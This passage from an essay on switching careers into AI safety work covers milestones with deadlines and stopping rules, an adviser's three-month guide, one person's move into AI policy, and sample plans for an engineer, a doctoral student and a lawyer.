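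The analogy is loose. Only eight of the studies had people monitor behaviour and then measured an outcome, and those eight may have differed from the others in many ways. A bathroom scale also shows a result in seconds, and nobody can assess a research project that quickly. Another result in the same review is easier to apply. Monitoring had an effect of 0.55 when people did it in public and 0.47 when they reported it to someone, but only 0.19 when they kept it private. All these numbers may be too high, because a standard correction for unpublished results cut the average effect across the studies from 0.40 to 0.19, although Harkin and colleagues think the correction goes too far.

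An hours log is still worth keeping because it helps explain a missed milestone. Someone who planned to work 80 hours but worked only 25 missed it for lack of time. Someone who worked all 80 and produced nothing needs to learn something or find different work.

A job offer is a poor milestone, as it is a poor exit date, because the employer controls it. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* points out that even one of the top five candidates for a post is more likely to get a rejection than an offer. If a capable applicant has a 5% chance of an offer from each of 16 applications, she has a 56% chance of at least one, so 44% of equally capable people would miss the milestone through bad luck. A milestone such as "Send 16 applications by 31 July" depends only on her, and the replies are useful, though noisy, evidence.

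Every milestone needs a deadline, because without one it can't be missed. It also needs a rule for what happens if it is missed, or the person will carry on as before. In Wharton Global Youth's *5 Tips to Help You Know When It’s Time to Quit*, the former professional poker player Annie Duke suggests this wording: "If by (date), I have/haven't (reached a particular state), I'll quit." A player who has decided in advance to leave the table after losing $2,000 doesn't have to make that decision while upset about the money. Duke also recommends having a mentor who will hold the person to the commitment.

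Her rule covers only quitting. A career plan also needs a rule for what to do after succeeding, since someone who finishes a good memo with nothing planned next will probably look for another course.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people make different decisions if they have worked out what would count against their idea. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials of a training course with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Both groups attended the same number of sessions and learned the same business tools, but one group also learned to set out why their business should work, derive hypotheses from that and test them. One founder, who sold electronics, believed customers wanted a solution to their problem and didn't care about technical details. He advertised some memory cards as the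 answer for particular devices, and they sold much better than the rest.

The extra training raised the share of firms that abandoned their idea by 9.8 percentage points, in a sample where 34% did so overall. It also seems to have made founders more likely to change direction radically once or twice, rather than never or more than twice. Abandoning an idea is only good if the idea was bad, but in an analysis of 382 entrepreneurs from two trials of this training, the trained founders also judged more accurately which projects had value.

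A career changer has no weekly measure comparable to a sales figure, and the course taught much more than stopping rules. Still, "evaluation teams need people who can build test software" is the same kind of belief as the one about memory cards, and an engineer could test it by offering to build some of that software.

### The three-month guide

An adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people hoping to work on risks from AI wrote a six-step guide with the advice that comes up on almost every call. The steps overlap in practice. The adviser thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can move into the field within three months.

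1. Read and listen for a couple of dozen hours. The aim is to be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for half an hour and leave them thinking that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. That includes having a view, loosely held, on how fast AI will progress and which organisations have a sensible plan.
2. Run short tests of what suits you, each taking a weekend or a few evenings. Examples are a free technical course, a blog post about a think tank's report, a dashboard for some useful data, or an event. Being bored or miserable is a result too.
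3. Apply for fellowships and a few jobs, even if you aren't sure you're competitive. Some posts are open for only a couple of weeks, so it helps to set up alerts.
4. Talk to people who do the work. The adviser thinks half an hour over coffee can teach more than a month of studying alone, and a referral saves an employer time.
5. If applications aren't succeeding, practise deliberately and build up side projects, with specific goals and a way to get feedback on each.
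6. Do the work in public, so that people can correct it early and employers can find it. 80,000 Hours hired someone it had discovered through a career platform he built for AI safety, although he still had to go through a multi-stage assessment.

The adviser suggests putting about 25% of applications into ambitious "dream jobs", 50% into the person's main focus, and the rest into safer jobs outside AI safety that would build a particular skill, chosen to fit the person's situation. The adviser includes these safer jobs because they accept that side projects aren't enough for everybody. People without much relevant experience might first need to spend a year in an intermediate job, for example in software engineering, a congressional office or communications. Their move will take well over a year, so the three-month estimate applies to people who already have most of the skills.

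The guide is based on advising experience rather than a controlled comparison. The adviser reports that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. We would expect this if the steps work, but also if nearly everyone follows them, including those who never find a job, because most job seekers read, apply and talk to people. The guide doesn't include the number of people who followed the steps and failed.

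It also doesn't say how many hours a week the three months are based on. The adviser recommends reading for about half an hour a day, and at that rate 24 hours of reading would take seven weeks, more than half of the three months.

*How to be an AI safety research engineer* suggests a slower pace. It tells readers to expect upskilling and job hunting to take about a year, and to make sure they can afford it.

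### An engineer who did it in three months

Philippon, a software engineer in France, describes moving into AI policy in *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*. In summer 2023, Philippon thought all jobs in AI safety were extremely competitive and expected to need a few years to build skills and connections. But Philippon had just finished a degree that required keeping a job, and no longer had an excuse to stay in that job. Three months after leaving, Philippon had work in AI policy.

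The job, which ran from January 2024 to February 2025, was to organise international events, first a two-day AI seminar for the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council and then AI Safety Connect, a side event at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Most of the work was ordinary operations, such as sending invitations, dealing with venues and speakers, and keeping track of tasks. Knowledge of AI safety was useful mainly at the beginning, for deciding the schedule and the guest list.

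Those three months followed two years of involvement in the French effective altruism and AI safety communities. Philippon had read a lot, attended several conferences, lived with two people who worked on AI safety, and volunteered for CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. After leaving the software job, Philippon applied for anything suitable and did odd jobs at CeSIA, such as running events and proofreading, looking especially for tasks everybody else was neglecting.

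Philippon ignored an advertisement for the events job in CeSIA's chat because it was for an intern with event-planning experience. CeSIA's director then got in touch personally and recommended Philippon to the employer, who later said the recommendation was the main reason for the decision to hire. The employer also needed someone immediately who spoke French and knew about AI safety, and Philippon suspects there were no other candidates.

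Philippon concludes that it's somewhat easy to enter AI policy without experience for people who take initiative and accept some trade-offs. Philippon's own salary was low, and they accepted the job before knowing whether a grant would arrive. It eventually did, but they needed savings and unemployment benefits to cover the risk. They worked as a contractor with little supervision and found it the hardest job they had ever done. Their one piece of advice to their past self is to accept only if promised a specific amount of mentoring every week. The job was also temporary, and when it ended, Philippon took a break and began looking for another project.

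Philippon says the story might not generalise, and the luck in it supports that. There was also little planning. But the volunteering produced work that someone in the field had seen and was willing to vouch for, as a good milestone should. Someone starting without those two years would do better to plan for about a year and try to get the same result earlier.

### A year's plan for an engineer with a job

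Suppose a software engineer who wants to test AI models for dangerous capabilities begins his transition on 1 November 2026. He has $18,000 saved, spends $3,000 a month and saves $1,500 a month. He wants 12 months' runway, or $36,000, so he needs another $18,000, which will take 12 months to save. While he saves, he can also spend six hours a week preparing, or about 312 hours over the year.

| Date | Hours so far | Savings | Result | If he meets it | If he misses it |
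|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, 30 November | 26 | $19,500 | A one-page plan to reproduce a published test, sent to three people who do such work, and a conversation with someone in the field | Start the replication | Choose another test and three other people by 15 December |
| Month 3, 31 January | 78 | $22,500 | Main result reproduced, with code and a short write-up online | Ask a testing team for a small task | Take one more month, on a smaller result |
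| Month 6, 30 April | 156 | $27,000 | Task finished and accepted by the team | Start applying | Find the cause, then retry once by 25 June |
| Month 9, 31 July | 234 | $31,500 | 16 applications sent, and a written proposal for a six-month project sent to three teams | Agree a start date with whoever says yes | Send the rest by 31 August |
| Month 12, 31 October | 312 | $36,000 | Resignation sent, with a job or project to go to | Begin it | Stay, and tell a friend that the plan has ended |

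The first two milestones follow *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, which suggests replicating an interesting paper and seeing what problems come up. For longer projects, it recommends writing a one-page plan without jargon or references and sharing it with trusted researchers. An expert can read a page in five minutes and may save the engineer 50 hours of reproducing something nobody cares about.

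He should expect to miss at least one of these milestones. If he has an 80% chance of meeting each of the five, and they are independent, he has only a 33% chance of meeting them all. So he should give the last column as much thought as the one before it, and fill it in now, before he has a missed milestone to explain away.

Suppose first that the year goes well. In January he publishes his replication, and a reader points out that his scoring counts a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. He fixes it in a weekend. The reader's team needs someone to check 20 test questions for similar errors, so he checks them, and the team accepts his work in April. By July he has sent four applications to large AI companies, eight to smaller testing groups and four for machine learning jobs outside AI safety. He gets two interviews and no offers. But the reader's team agrees to take him on for six months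 without pay, starting when he has worked out his notice.

On 31 October he has $36,000 and resigns, with the safeguards that make an exit date hold. The project will cost him $18,000, leaving enough money for another six months. His plan also needs a rule that if nobody is paying him when the project ends, he starts applying for software jobs the same week. If one of his earlier applications had brought a good offer in August, he should have taken it and ignored the remaining dates, since the plan sets only the latest time to start.

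Now suppose that the team hasn't accepted his task by 30 April. His log narrows down the cause. If it shows 60 hours instead of 156, he never really had six hours a week, and he needs a smaller task or a shorter working week. If he did the hours but the team stopped answering emails, he has learned nothing about his ability, and should offer the finished work to another team. (In that case he has been turned away, or just forgotten, and more study won't help.)

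Suppose he spent 150 hours, and the team returned his work twice because he hadn't checked whether the differences between two models could be due to chance. This is bad news, but it identifies a specific skill he lacks. He has until 25 June to learn only the statistics this task requires and submit a smaller version. If the team accepts it, his last two dates move eight weeks later. His savings will still reach the target on the original schedule, so he will leave with a little more than he planned.

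If he fails again, he doesn't get a third attempt. He has now failed twice because of the same gap, and six hours a week may be too little to close it. So he uses the adviser's concession and looks for an intermediate job where he would analyse experiments every day. He starts one on 1 August 2027 and writes down that it ends on 31 July 2028, nine months after his original exit date. If he has ten useful years left, the job must make him about 8% more productive to make up for the nine-month delay, which seems likely if he picked it to fix a weakness that other people identified. If he keeps saving at the same rate, he will have $49,500 by then, enough for more than 16 months, so he can't give money as a reason to stay.

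He might also decide that he dislikes the work, but he would have spent only some evenings on it and would still have his salary and savings.

### A shorter plan for a doctoral student

A doctoral student usually has a stipend, a supervisor and time for research, so she needs less savings and can make the transition faster. Her main obstacle may be that her supervisor works on something else. Suppose she is in the second year of a doctorate on image recognition and can spend two days a week trying interpretability research.

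One interpretability researcher's guide for newcomers allows at most a month for the basics, with a warning not to expect to feel finished. Next come two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, chosen for quick feedback rather than originality. After that, the newcomer works in sprints of one or two weeks, reviews each one, and changes projects unless the current one is going very well. The guide includes several essential exercises, such as coding a small language model from scratch, so someone with two days a week might need to double these times.

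Her plan could have three dates:

- By the end of December, she has coded the small model and done one throwaway project, and has asked her supervisor whether a chapter of her thesis could be about interpretability.
- By the end of February, she has written up one sprint, and a researcher outside her department has told her what is wrong with it.
- By the end of May, she has either her supervisor's agreement to the chapter or a second supervisor for it. If she gets it, the chapter is direct work and she can stay where she is.

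If she gets no agreement but the outside reader thinks well of her work, she applies for research posts and for a placement with a safety team. If the reader and her own experience both suggest that the work doesn't suit her, she stops, and decides whether the doctorate is worth finishing on its own merits. She shouldn't finish it by default and plan to reconsider AI safety afterwards.

The guide makes switching the default, so she needs a reason to continue a project but not to drop it. This works well for practice, because she loses only two weeks on a weak idea, but it would be a bad way to run a whole career, since someone who changes topic every two weeks never finishes anything that other people can use. The trained founders in Camuffo and colleagues' trials tended to change direction radically once or twice. She could similarly allow herself as many sprints as she likes until February,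 but only one change of topic after that.

### A plan for someone entering policy

Policy work needs different milestones, because a beginner's mistakes can harm other people and the beginner may never find out. For example, a legislator's office might repeat an error from a beginner's memo. So at every milestone, an experienced reader should review the work before any official sees it.

Suppose a junior lawyer wants to work on AI legislation. By the end of the first month, she has chosen one bill or open consultation, written a two-page summary of what it requires, and had someone who has worked on legislation correct the summary. By the end of the third month, she has drafted a section of a consultation response for an organisation, which checks the section and submits it under its own name. By the end of the sixth month, she has applied for ten supervised posts in legislative offices,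 regulators and think tanks, and has asked two people who know her work to be references.

If she can't find anyone to check her work by the third month, the rule is to look for supervision elsewhere rather than go ahead alone. An ordinary policy job would do. The employers who told 80,000 Hours that one to three years of general policy experience is plenty said it can include wide reading, building relationships, understanding legislation, contributing to consultations, and legal work, so some of the lawyer's current job may already count. When she gets an offer, she should follow Philippon's advice and ask how many hours of mentoring come with it.

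Some newcomers wait because they don't yet know what good AI policy would look like, though a junior employee will mostly work on somebody else's policy. One person, who had read books and listened to many podcasts on the subject, asked whether it made sense to apply before having well-developed views. Someone replied that probably nobody is confident about the best policy, that forming one's own view could take some time, and that think tanks' proposals were a good place to look in the meantime.

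Publishing everything is also riskier in policy than in engineering. When asked about this, the 80,000 Hours adviser agreed that people who want to be legislative staff or work in think tanks should be thoughtful about how they appear online, and that early on they may need to earn trust by working on an agenda they didn't choose. Being known still matters, but a few people who will vouch for you can be enough. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* similarly recommends being careful by default with controversial claims, particularly in policy. So the lawyer's memo can count as finished when three well-placed people have read it, even if it never goes online.

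### How good the first plan has to be

All of these plans are guesses, and a careful person could spend months improving them. One essay for people who want to do something important but can't commit to anything argues that they should start with whatever plan they have. In its example, Alice and Bob are high school students. Alice plans to join a particular company, learn a skill, move to a second company, get onto a United Nations committee and eventually run the whole organisation. Bob correctly tells her that this will never work. He intends to improve his general abilities and wait for a better plan.

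The essay predicts that Alice will do more good, because she will keep discovering what is wrong with her plan and will meet people and find opportunities on the way. Bob will get no such feedback at home. On this view, the first plan doesn't have to be good or even feasible, but it must be very concrete, and the person must be willing to change it. The real example is GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to evaluate charities working on global poverty and health. A critic could have told them, perhaps correctly, that other causes were more important. But they were the ones who learned how charities work, built a team, and later ran a much larger project that looked at riskier causes.

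Bob's plan is an almost pure case of indefinite deferral, and the essay correctly identifies what is wrong with it. The evidence for Alice's approach is weaker. People know about GiveWell because it succeeded, and few people write about founders who started just as boldly in 2007 but closed two years later. The author admits that success takes a lot of luck, and that most of their own attempts to throw themselves into something failed. Without knowing how many other people did the same and failed, we can't conclude from GiveWell's success that this approach usually works.

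The argument also depends on mistakes doing little harm and being quick to notice. Alice will find out within months whether the first company wants her, but she might be 40 before she learns anything about the United Nations. She could learn much sooner if her first milestone were to talk to two people who have served on such a committee. Some mistakes are too harmful to learn from by making them, such as resigning with two months' savings, giving up a job that a visa depends on, or lobbying without supervision. Bob's caution is sensible in those cases, as long as he uses it to choose a smaller first step.

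Another problem is the essay's advice to weigh the options so thoroughly that no part of you wants to keep deliberating. An anxious person could spend a year trying and may never get there. A time limit would work better. Bob could give himself two evenings to list what he might do, then choose the option he can test most easily and write down the result he wants, a date, who will review it, and what he will do if it goes badly. If the choice turns out to be wrong, he will have lost a few weekends, but he will have a specific plan to improve instead of a general intention to be better prepared.
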